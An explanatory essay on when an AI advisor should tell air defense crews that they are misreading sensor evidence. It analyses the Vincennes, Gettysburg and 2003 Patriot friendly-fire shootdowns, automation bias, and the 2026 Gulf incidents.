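# When an AI advisor should contradict an operator's threat expectation under time pressure

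## The decision, the people and the machines involved

Air defense crews, on warships and at missile batteries on land, watch their sensors for aircraft and missiles that might attack them or the people they protect. When an object they cannot identify comes toward them, they may have a few minutes, and sometimes only seconds, to decide whether it is an attacker and whether to shoot it down. They usually already have some idea of how likely an attack is, from intelligence reports, the last few hours of fighting and what has happened to other crews, and this expectation affects how they interpret weak or contradictory evidence. Usually that helps, because a crew that assessed every new object from scratch would be too slow. Sometimes it leads a crew to kill people who posed no threat, or to hold fire while a missile comes in. The question is when an AI system advising a crew should tell them,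 in the little time available, that they are probably misreading the evidence.

The operator is the person or crew who must decide whether to act. The advisor is the AI system, which informs or recommends but does not decide or fire. A contact is an object on the sensors that nobody has reliably identified. A threat expectation is the operator's belief about whether an attack is under way, formed before weighing the evidence on a given contact. A challenge is a message in which the advisor tells the operator that the evidence fits the operator's reading poorly.

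Militaries already use advisory software, mostly to find targets faster. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to help staff identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used Maven extensively in the war with Iran that began in February 2026, and got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, has said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only advises, although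 such software already shapes lethal decisions and can introduce errors of its own. A human who relies on a machine's output to decide is a weaker safeguard than Cooper's assurance suggests, and faster decisions leave less time for anyone to object.

### From detection to engagement

A contact becomes a target in steps. Radar first detects an echo. The system links successive echoes into a track, a moving point with a position, course and speed, and may discard tracks that look like weather or other clutter. It sends an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, a radio signal that the transponder on a friendly aircraft answers. Then a person or the computer classifies the track as friend, unknown or hostile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists the evidence used for this classification as the track's location and speed, the result of the IFF query,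 and the object's electronic emissions. Finally, the commander decides whether to engage or hold, under rules of engagement specific to the theater.

An operator's threat expectation can influence classification more than detection or tracking, because classification requires judgment, while the other two are close to plain measurement. For example, a fast aircraft heading toward the ship may be an attacker or an airliner on its usual route.

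IFF comes closest to settling whether a contact is hostile, but only when the contact replies. Both commercial and military aircraft use it, as New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) explains, and a valid friendly reply is strong evidence. Silence is much weaker evidence, because a friendly aircraft may also seem silent if its transponder has failed, the receiving equipment is faulty or the crew misreads it. A 1991 US Navy training manual, quoted in the 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, warned that the IFF equipment might well be faulty and advised crews to get as many aircraft as possible onto a contact that gave no reply. If time was short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual is old and current rules may differ, but it shows that a threat expectation can come from official training as well as from nerves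 or rumor.

Many of the best-known cases involve two American systems. Aegis, the US Navy's air defense system for ships, combines a powerful radar, computers that sort what the radar picks up, and missiles that the system guides to the target. Patriot does much the same from a battery on land. The US Army and allies such as Kuwait operate it, and its main purpose in the Gulf is to stop Iranian ballistic missiles.

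Both systems offer several levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person examines each track and assigns its identity. At the next, the computer assigns the identity. Above that, the computer also picks out the threatening tracks, and a person orders the shot. At the highest level, the computer fires by itself at anything that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. The operator's question then changes from whether to shoot to whether there is a reason to stop the shot, which a hurried crew can easily fail to ask.

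The Army and the Navy came to use these very similar machines differently. On an Aegis ship, several officers and enlisted sailors work to identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. In guidance from 2002, the Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot and stressed how little time a ballistic missile leaves for a decision. An advisor aboard ship would be addressing people who are still forming a judgment, while one at a Patriot battery under that guidance would have been addressing people who supervise a judgment the computer has already made.

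### Two errors, and two reasons for them

The operator can attack something harmless or fail to stop an attacker, and neither error can be undone. Given the same evidence, a crew that demands more proof before it fires will spare more airliners but let more attackers through. To reduce both errors, the crew needs better evidence or a better reading of the evidence it has. An advisor that works from the same sensors as the crew therefore helps by catching what the crew has misread or overlooked. However, a false challenge, one made when the operator's reading was right, may persuade the crew to hold fire on a real attacker or to shoot at a friend.

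How often each error is likely to occur depends on the base rate, meaning how common something is before anyone considers the particular evidence. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm sounds whenever there is a fire, and also whenever someone burns the toast. If the toast burns once a week and the kitchen catches fire once in thirty years, toast will set off about 1,560 alarms for every one set off by a fire. Even though the alarm detects every fire, any given alarm is almost certainly caused by toast. The household has time to check each one, but an air defense crew often does not.

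Military base rates can be even more lopsided. Brookings, the Washington think tank, cites a count by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, for the first thirty days of combat in Iraq in 2003. There were nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per attack. A crew's odds on a given contact were somewhat different, because a ballistic missile normally looks and behaves quite unlike an aircraft on the sensors, and only ambiguous contacts pose the problem. Base rates also change, and on the first day of a war they can change a lot within an hour. A threat expectation is at its best the operator's running estimate of the base rate, so an advisor has no reason to treat it as a mistake merely because it is strong. It becomes a mistake when it is out of date or when it changes what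 the crew believes the instruments show.

The other source of error is how the operator treats the machine. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tried the company's Autopilot driving software and wrote in an email that he had got so comfortable that he ended up "blowing by exits because I was immersed in emails or calls". He added that he knew this was not a recommended use, so his inattention did not come from ignorance of the system's limits.

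The bias takes two forms: people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they act on a wrong instruction from it. An advisor can cause both. A crew that has come to rely on the advisor's challenges may assume it is right when none comes. Making the advisor more accurate does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whose review Kahn and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper, reported that people made significantly more such errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

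People also make the opposite error of rejecting a machine's output when they should believe it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The 2026 paper tests for both errors with a simplified task similar to the operator's. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. They had seven or ten seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy by its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture for themselves, the public sample followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of the trials analyzed. Cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as the public did. How well tested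 the source was mattered more to the cadets than whether it was a machine.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of better-calibrated trust, which military training may have produced. Skill could also explain part of it. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are sure of what they saw have less reason to change their answers. The experiment also left out the threat expectation, since respondents had no reason to think an attack was coming, and their lives were not at risk.

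### Where the expectation comes from

What a challenge asks of the operator depends on which way the expectation points and on who or what supplied it.

Sometimes the operator expects an attack despite evidence against one. The crew of the American cruiser Vincennes was in this position in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner that its own Aegis system correctly showed to be climbing. An advisor that challenges the operator in this situation is in effect telling the crew to wait. Waiting may save an airliner, but if the attack is real, the crew may lose the seconds it needed to save the ship.

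Sometimes the operator expects no attack but the evidence points to one, as with the US frigate Stark, which an Iraqi jet struck in 1987. An advisor that challenges the operator in this situation is asking the crew to look again and get ready. Some preparations carry little risk, since a crew can man its weapons or radio a warning without firing. But a crew already on edge may respond to the advisor's doubt by launching a weapon immediately.

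In other cases the operator's expectation comes from a machine, such as a radar computer or warning satellite that has labeled something hostile. Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 shot down allied aircraft after accepting such labels, while Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, declined in 1983 to believe a satellite warning of American missiles. To accept an AI advisor's challenge, the operator must trust one machine over another, and automation bias makes this harder. Much depends on whether the advisor has independent information, because if it relies on the same faulty track, it will repeat the error and appear to confirm it. These situations can also overlap, because a crew primed by intelligence reports to expect an attack will more readily believe a computer that labels a contact hostile.

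### The shootdowns of 2026

Well-equipped forces still make errors of this kind. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and all six crew members ejected safely (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, a loss the US military preliminarily attributed to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

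No official finding on why either happened was public in early December 2026. In March CENTCOM announced an investigation into the F-15E losses. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a list updated in October, records them as friendly fire and gives no cause. Unofficial accounts differ even on the weapon. New Lines Magazine reported that in the first days people generally believed a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three...* found this plausible from the damage to one of the jets but could not confirm it. Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, still described the F/A-18 account as uncorroborated. In June three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said that their low-level raid on an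 American base in Kuwait had confused the defenders, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

The term "incorrect targeting" labels what happened to the F-16 without explaining why it happened. On the day the assessment came out, the Pentagon's chief spokesman announced that the department would use the term from then on for any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet. It was unclear whether anything hit it directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

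Iranian attacks preceded both shootdowns, so whoever fired had good reason to expect more. This is equally consistent with a threat expectation that outweighed the evidence, a dead transponder, or a wrong label from a computer. New Lines Magazine drew a warning about AI from the Kuwaiti case but offered no evidence that AI had played a part, and none of these accounts places an AI advisor in either engagement.

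## How a crew's expectation outweighed the evidence on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and IFF replies second by second, along with many of the buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare what the crew believed with what the instruments showed.

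The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how the Vincennes crew's expectation outweighed the evidence. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his superiors General George Crist, head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own assessments. The US military was investigating itself, and all three men defended the ship's commander, Captain Rogers. But the ship's data tapes contradicted much of what the crew remembered, and Fogarty set out the contradictions in detail.

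### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The crew had good reasons to expect an air attack. In late June Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, where military and civilian aircraft shared an airfield. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same field during a battle with American ships. Standing orders required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The orders also warned that a suicide attacker would probably seem to be operating normally until the last moment, so behaving like an airliner was not enough to clear a contact.

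Experience also gave the crew reason to expect a military aircraft. Of the 150 radio warnings that American ships had issued to aircraft over the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Yet a single control center in the region handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July.

At 06:43 GMT the Vincennes and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on Iranian gunboats, some of which had earlier shot at the cruiser's helicopter. Four minutes later the cruiser's radar picked up Flight 655, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. A sailor gave it the "unknown assumed enemy" label that the orders required. Another sailor, responsible for identifying contacts, checked the timetable of commercial flights. Flight 655 was scheduled to leave at 06:20, 27 minutes before the radar picked it up.

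At 06:50 the sailor identifying contacts announced a possible F-14. He had seen an IFF reply in Mode II, which the Airbus was not equipped to send, with a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor had to set the range from which his console received replies, and he left it set to the airfield's distance for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew toward the ship. Atmospheric conditions that morning could have carried a signal from the airfield that far. When the tactical information coordinator queried the contact again, he got only a Mode III reply, which any aircraft can send. The crew kept the F-14 label, and another sailor added it to the large screens that the senior officers watched.

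The surface battle worsened in the same minute. One of the cruiser's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center, the darkened room from which the crew fought.

At 06:51 the crew of the Vincennes told headquarters that an F-14 was closing and that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. Headquarters agreed, provided the crew warned the aircraft first. The crew had been sending warnings since 06:49 without an answer. Fogarty thought the airline's pilots were probably not listening on the emergency frequency because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centers. The aircraft reached 20 miles at 06:52. Rogers had a request to fire but waited because the ship had not detected the radar signals a fighter would emit.

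Shortly after 06:53:45, with the contact about 15 miles away, the information coordinator began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this whenever the voice circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Aegis showed the contact above 11,000 feet and still climbing. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned air corridor.

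Several of the crew's radio warnings to the contact included its altitude, which rose from 4,000 feet at 06:49 to 7,000 at 06:51, then to 9,000 and 10,000 at 06:52. Nobody seems to have compared these numbers and noticed that the contact was climbing.

The mistaken belief also persisted after the shooting. Several of the crew remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet and descending when the ship fired. Its wreckage did fall through that altitude, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Nearly ten hours later, the Vincennes was still reporting 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. In his first public account, Crowe said the plane was diving outside its corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out when Fogarty's findings appeared.

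### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty could not explain how the information coordinator, a trained sailor, had reported a descent while his own console showed a climb, so he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. From their analysis, he concluded that the coordinator appeared to have distorted the data "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The investigators called this scenario fulfillment.

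On this account, the coordinator became convinced at 06:50 that the contact was an F-14. It flew toward the ship and ignored every warning, which fitted an attack. He would have expected an attacker to descend and speed up, and he reported that it was doing both. Crist quoted the specialists' view that in such a state "the mind may reject incongruent data". Most of the crew's other inferences relied on ambiguous evidence. A contact that does not answer the radio may be hostile or may not be listening, and a crew that expects an attack will tend to assume it is hostile. But the altitude was not ambiguous, and the expectation seems to have changed what the coordinator thought he had read.

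The error then spread because other people trusted him. He considered the officer directly above him weak and inexperienced, and he took the lead himself. The captain's air warfare officer, who had five years aboard, passed on the reports without checking the altitude displayed on the console in front of him. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and relied on the air warfare officer. Three other crew members remembered a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently.

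Scenario fulfillment is still a diagnosis made after the fact. The specialists reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty hedged their conclusion with "appears" and "may". He also offered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator called out only the range and his listeners took it for altitude, or that he confused the two figures on his screen. Either mistake is easy to imagine, because at 12 miles the aircraft was a little above 12,000 feet, so the two numbers looked alike, and the range was falling while the altitude rose. Even then, expectation may explain why nobody who heard a falling number asked what it referred to.

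### The track number, the displays and the software

Other explanations put more of the blame on the equipment. One concerns the number the crew used for the contact. The Vincennes first called it track 4474. At 06:48 the cruiser's computer matched it to an aircraft that USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, was reporting as track 4131, and adopted that number. Three minutes later a British warship, HMS Manchester, used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the southeast. Anyone on the Vincennes who then called up the old number would have received the course, speed and altitude of the wrong plane.

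Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But someone could still have called up the old number, 4474, and his own timeline shows one person doing so for five seconds at 06:52. The strike aircraft was then flying at 448 knots. Two of the Vincennes's crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, when its speed was about 380. This could be a coincidence, but it is the best evidence in the report for the track-number explanation. The coordinator's own reports fit that explanation less well, because he remembered announcing a falling altitude at 11, perhaps 10, and 9 miles, which were the airliner's ranges. The old number may have confused someone in the room without causing the coordinator's error.

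The display design is a stronger candidate. The large screens showed a contact's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude. To find that, a crew member had to select the contact and read a figure on a small display at his console. The display gave only the current altitude, so to notice a trend he had to remember the previous figure. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a fix for the manual range setting that had probably produced the false F-14 reading. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending". When he released the findings, Frank Carlucci, the secretary of defense, promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

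In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding uses the Vincennes as one of four cases to argue that many accidents begin with how the military buys software, years before the battle. In his account, contractors design a system from a fixed list of requirements, and the people who will use it can comment only near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change the basic design. He argues that this leads to confusing interfaces, dangers that nobody discovered because the designers misjudged how crews would use the system, and known faults that nobody fixes. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that mattered for safety were made at the concept stage.

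Ding's argument helps explain why Fogarty and Crowe both wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, yet both asked for the design to change. Ding would count this as a software failure, because a system can meet every technical requirement and still not meet its users' needs. The Gulf was narrow and full of airliners, and Fogarty came close to making Ding's point when he observed that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean.

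These explanations are compatible with scenario fulfillment, and each probably accounts for part of what happened. A poor display explains how the crew could miss that the aircraft was climbing, but not why they mistakenly thought it was descending, which made it look more dangerous. Expectation explains that better, although a single misheard report on a shared voice circuit could also have led several people to the same mistake.

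### The people who doubted

At least one officer on the Vincennes saw in time that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. At 06:51 he noticed it climbing slowly at around 8,000 to 9,000 feet, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" to Rogers and the air warfare officer. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. About three minutes remained, but the official timeline contains no follow-up to the remark, and Crowe found that nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label.

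The officer had said the contact might be an airliner but not why he thought so. Rogers already knew that an unidentified aircraft in the Gulf might be an airliner. He may not have known that this one had been climbing since takeoff, which had prompted the officer's remark.

There was more doubt aboard the Sides. Also at 06:51, two of its crew concluded from the contact's altitude and Mode III code that it was a "HAJ" flight, the crews' nickname for Flight 655. They remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. By 06:53, according to an observer aboard, people in the frigate's combat information center were yelling about a commercial aircraft.

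The captain of the Sides judged in that same minute that the contact was not a threat, based on how far from his ship it would pass, the F-14's capabilities against ships, the lack of radar signals and what had happened on earlier occasions. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. Fogarty's findings don't support the common account that he recognized an airliner, or that he kept quiet because he trusted the cruiser's Aegis system. He may still have thought the contact was an F-14, since he considered what an F-14 could do to a ship, and the report gives no motive for his silence. The timeline contains no message passing either his judgment or his crew's to the Vincennes, which by then had tactical command of his ship.

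### What an advisor could have told the Vincennes

An advisor connected to Aegis would have had the correct altitude throughout. If it also had access to the console settings and the flight timetable, it could have challenged the crew at three points.

| Time (GMT) | What the ship's data supported | What an advisor could have said |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | Aegis linked only a Mode III reply to this contact. The console that showed Mode II was listening at the range of the airfield. | "The F-14 reply may have come from Bandar Abbas. Reset the range and query again." |
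| 06:51 | The contact had climbed steadily since takeoff and was inside a commercial air corridor. Flight 655 was late. | "Contact climbing since takeoff, inside an airway. Could be Flight 655. Ask Sides what it sees." |
| 06:53:45 | Aegis showed about 11,400 feet and rising, while the crew was reporting a descent. | "Altitude reports are wrong. Contact is climbing." |

None of these messages identifies the contact as an airliner, because the data did not establish that. Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial routes and used civilian IFF codes. An advisor that identified the contact as an airliner would have been correct only by chance. "Contact is climbing" was a measurement that anyone with a console could have checked in a second or two.

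The three senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered to the decision. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his own computers. Crowe doubted that altitude would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. He also argued that removing the F-14 label would have made little difference, since the contact would still have been an assumed enemy that flew toward the ship and did not answer. He thought Rogers was entitled to suspect it "until proved otherwise".

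Crowe's argument is serious because it means a correct challenge can fail when the crew requires proof of innocence. But Rogers had let the contact pass the 20-mile mark because one expected sign of an attack was missing, so contrary evidence could still affect him. The message at 06:51 looks more useful than the one at 06:53:45, although it is less certain. It would have left about three minutes to query the contact again and speak to the Sides, where two sailors had already recognized the flight. The later message would have reached Rogers when he believed he had seconds left and someone he trusted was shouting the opposite in the same room.

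Fogarty also recommended a study of stress in the crews of ships like the Vincennes, and the Navy later began a research program on decisions under pressure. But the combination of a real threat, a tired crew and a friendly or harmless contact occurred again 36 years later on another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg.

### The Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after both crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet, according to the Navy investigation described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy published a redacted version of the investigation in December 2025.

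The Gettysburg's crew was right that an attack was under way but mistaken about what else was in the air. A few hours earlier, the Truman's aircraft had struck the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. According to Marine Corps Times, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, almost any fast object approaching the carrier would have been hostile. The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took the first for a cruise missile.

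*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) gives a chronology from the investigation that suggests how the belief may have arisen. All the aircraft in the strike were back by 21:51 GMT, but fighters on defensive patrol, a radar plane and some Super Hornets that had been refueling other jets were still flying. The Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the mission briefing, and these left out the defensive patrol plan.

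The systems that should have helped the crew catch their mistake were failing. Besides IFF, the ship relied on Link 16, a data network that friendly ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Link 16 was down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. The watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the preceding week. In the five hours before the shooting, IFF failed and the crew reset it five times, but nobody reported this up the chain of command. The people on watch when the jets appeared did not know IFF was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having radar trouble.

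In Shukla's chronology, the Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 23:23. At 23:24 it announced that it was engaging and fired the first missile, then fired the second about 40 seconds later. Marine Corps Times puts the shots a minute or so later, at 23:25 to 23:26. Either way, the crew had very little time between detecting the jets and firing. The leading jet was then at 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the Truman's approach controllers, so people on the carrier knew what it was.

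At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the crew had identified a missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the strike group's watch, did not order the Gettysburg to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Most of the five minutes passed after the ship had fired both missiles. Only an immediate order could have saved the first jet, and even that might have been too late, but a quicker order might have prevented the second shot. The delay was still dangerous because the crew had also targeted a third Super Hornet, though it did not fire at that jet.

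### Missing backup

The Navy's own summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for a subordinate's duty to speak up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. The other two causes listed are too little training with the rest of the strike group and poor cohesion across it. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting.

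Backup of this kind depends on knowing something that the superior does not. A sailor who believed that IFF was working and that every friendly aircraft had landed had no grounds to object, however bold he was. On the Vincennes, an officer had grounds and spoke up, but not forcefully. The Navy's phrase therefore covers at least two problems. An advisor might supply the missing fact in either case, but that will not be enough if the crew pays the advisor no more attention than Rogers paid to "possible COMAIR".

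Both ships also worked under what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates act on their own judgment unless a superior stops them. This saves time, and Shukla thinks it suits situations where all the systems work and everyone has the same information. Its weakness is that silence counts as approval, so the officers who could have stopped the Gettysburg had about a minute to recognize the mistake and veto the shot.

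The investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain more harshly than Fogarty had judged Rogers. They found his decision wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported that they also found it neither reasonable nor prudent. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. Fogarty had called Rogers prudent based on the information Rogers had and used, much of which was wrong. An advisor is meant to bring the captain more of the information in the ship's systems, so a captain who has one may find it harder to defend a wrong decision by saying he wasn't told.

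### What an advisor could have told the Gettysburg

The Vincennes crew misread correct sensor data, but on the Gettysburg much of the data was itself wrong or missing. At 23:23, an advisor that relied on the ship's IFF and Link 16 would have found no friendly reply, no reported friendly position and an attack in progress, so it would probably have agreed with the crew. A Navy official quoted by TWZ said the IFF problem affected the whole surface fleet, so an advisor running the same software would not have helped on other ships either.

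To do better, the advisor would have needed to know that IFF was failing. The watch officer's log and the record of resets, both on board, showed this. By about 23:00 the advisor could have said, "IFF has failed five times since early evening, so a missing reply is not a sign of an enemy." The crew did not have to decide in seconds at that point and could have asked the carrier to confirm which aircraft were airborne.

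There was even more time to correct the belief that everyone had landed. From 21:51 onward, the carrier knew which aircraft it had not yet recovered. An advisor with that list could have said, "Friendly aircraft still flying, including tankers." But the data link was failing and the crew knew too little about the plan to supply the list themselves, so the advisor would have needed to get it another way, even if that meant a sailor typing in what the carrier read out over the radio.

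If neither message had been sent, the advisor's best remaining chance at 23:23 was to compare the track with the carrier's landing traffic. With a feed from the approach controllers, it could have warned, "Track matches a jet on approach to Truman. Hold fire and confirm by voice." That request would have been more dangerous than any an advisor could have made at 21:51, because the Houthis had been firing cruise missiles that night and, if the match was wrong, the crew would have used its last minute to check a track that was really a missile.

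The evidence improved soon after the first launch, when the crew of the second jet saw the first one hit and called Mayday. An advisor that could hear the aircraft's radio frequency would have had a reason to say "Possible friendly hit. Hold fire." It would have had less than 40 seconds to hear the call, recognize what it meant and alert someone who could stop the second missile.

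## When the machine or its data supplies the threat expectation

The Vincennes crew misread a computer that had the contact's altitude right, but in Iraq in 2003 the computer was wrong. Twice within two weeks, US Army Patriot batteries fired at what their screens showed as an incoming missile and destroyed a friendly aircraft, killing three airmen in all. The crews already expected missile attacks, but they believed each contact was a missile because the machine had identified it as one.

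### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq, began its descent toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A nearby Patriot battery was there mainly to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles, but its rules also let it fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The battery's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men aboard.

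The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which had the Tornado's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. The board found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement. Part of the problem was how the Patriot's computer identified missiles. It compared each contact's flight profile and some other characteristics with criteria that covered the many anti-radiation missiles found worldwide, instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. These criteria were so broad that a jet descending toward the airfield could meet them.

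The computer based its label partly on a missing IFF reply. When the crew sent a query and heard nothing, the silence seemed to support the label, but the computer had already taken it into account.

The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault the cockpit instruments might not show. The ground crew had checked the transponder before engine start and the navigator had checked his switches in flight, so the airmen had no reason to use the procedures for an aircraft without IFF. The Patriot battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

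People elsewhere might have recognized the aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. The board considered it likely that a wider view of the air traffic would have helped the crew. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the contact when the Tornado's flight path changed. But if the contact had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have killed the crew while they waited.

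*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM's investigation blamed the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", without negligence. A working transponder would have prevented the shot. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already shown the problem. The military had reason to know that a missing IFF reply was weak evidence of a threat, yet the computer's criteria and the crew's rules gave it a lot of weight.

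### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless a person stops it, but could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied both shootdowns for the Army.

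On 2 April two Navy F/A-18 Hornets were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Intelligence briefings had predicted heavy attacks there with chemical warheads. One Patriot battery reported a missile to the battalion's command center, which entered the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading toward it. CENTCOM's summary of its investigation, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), described the crews as "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The Patriots destroyed one of the Hornets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

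According to CENTCOM, the command center ordered the launch. Hawley says instead that the tactical director at the center said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the rush. If Hawley is right, the order to prepare led to a launch because of the precaution that commanders had introduced after the Tornado.

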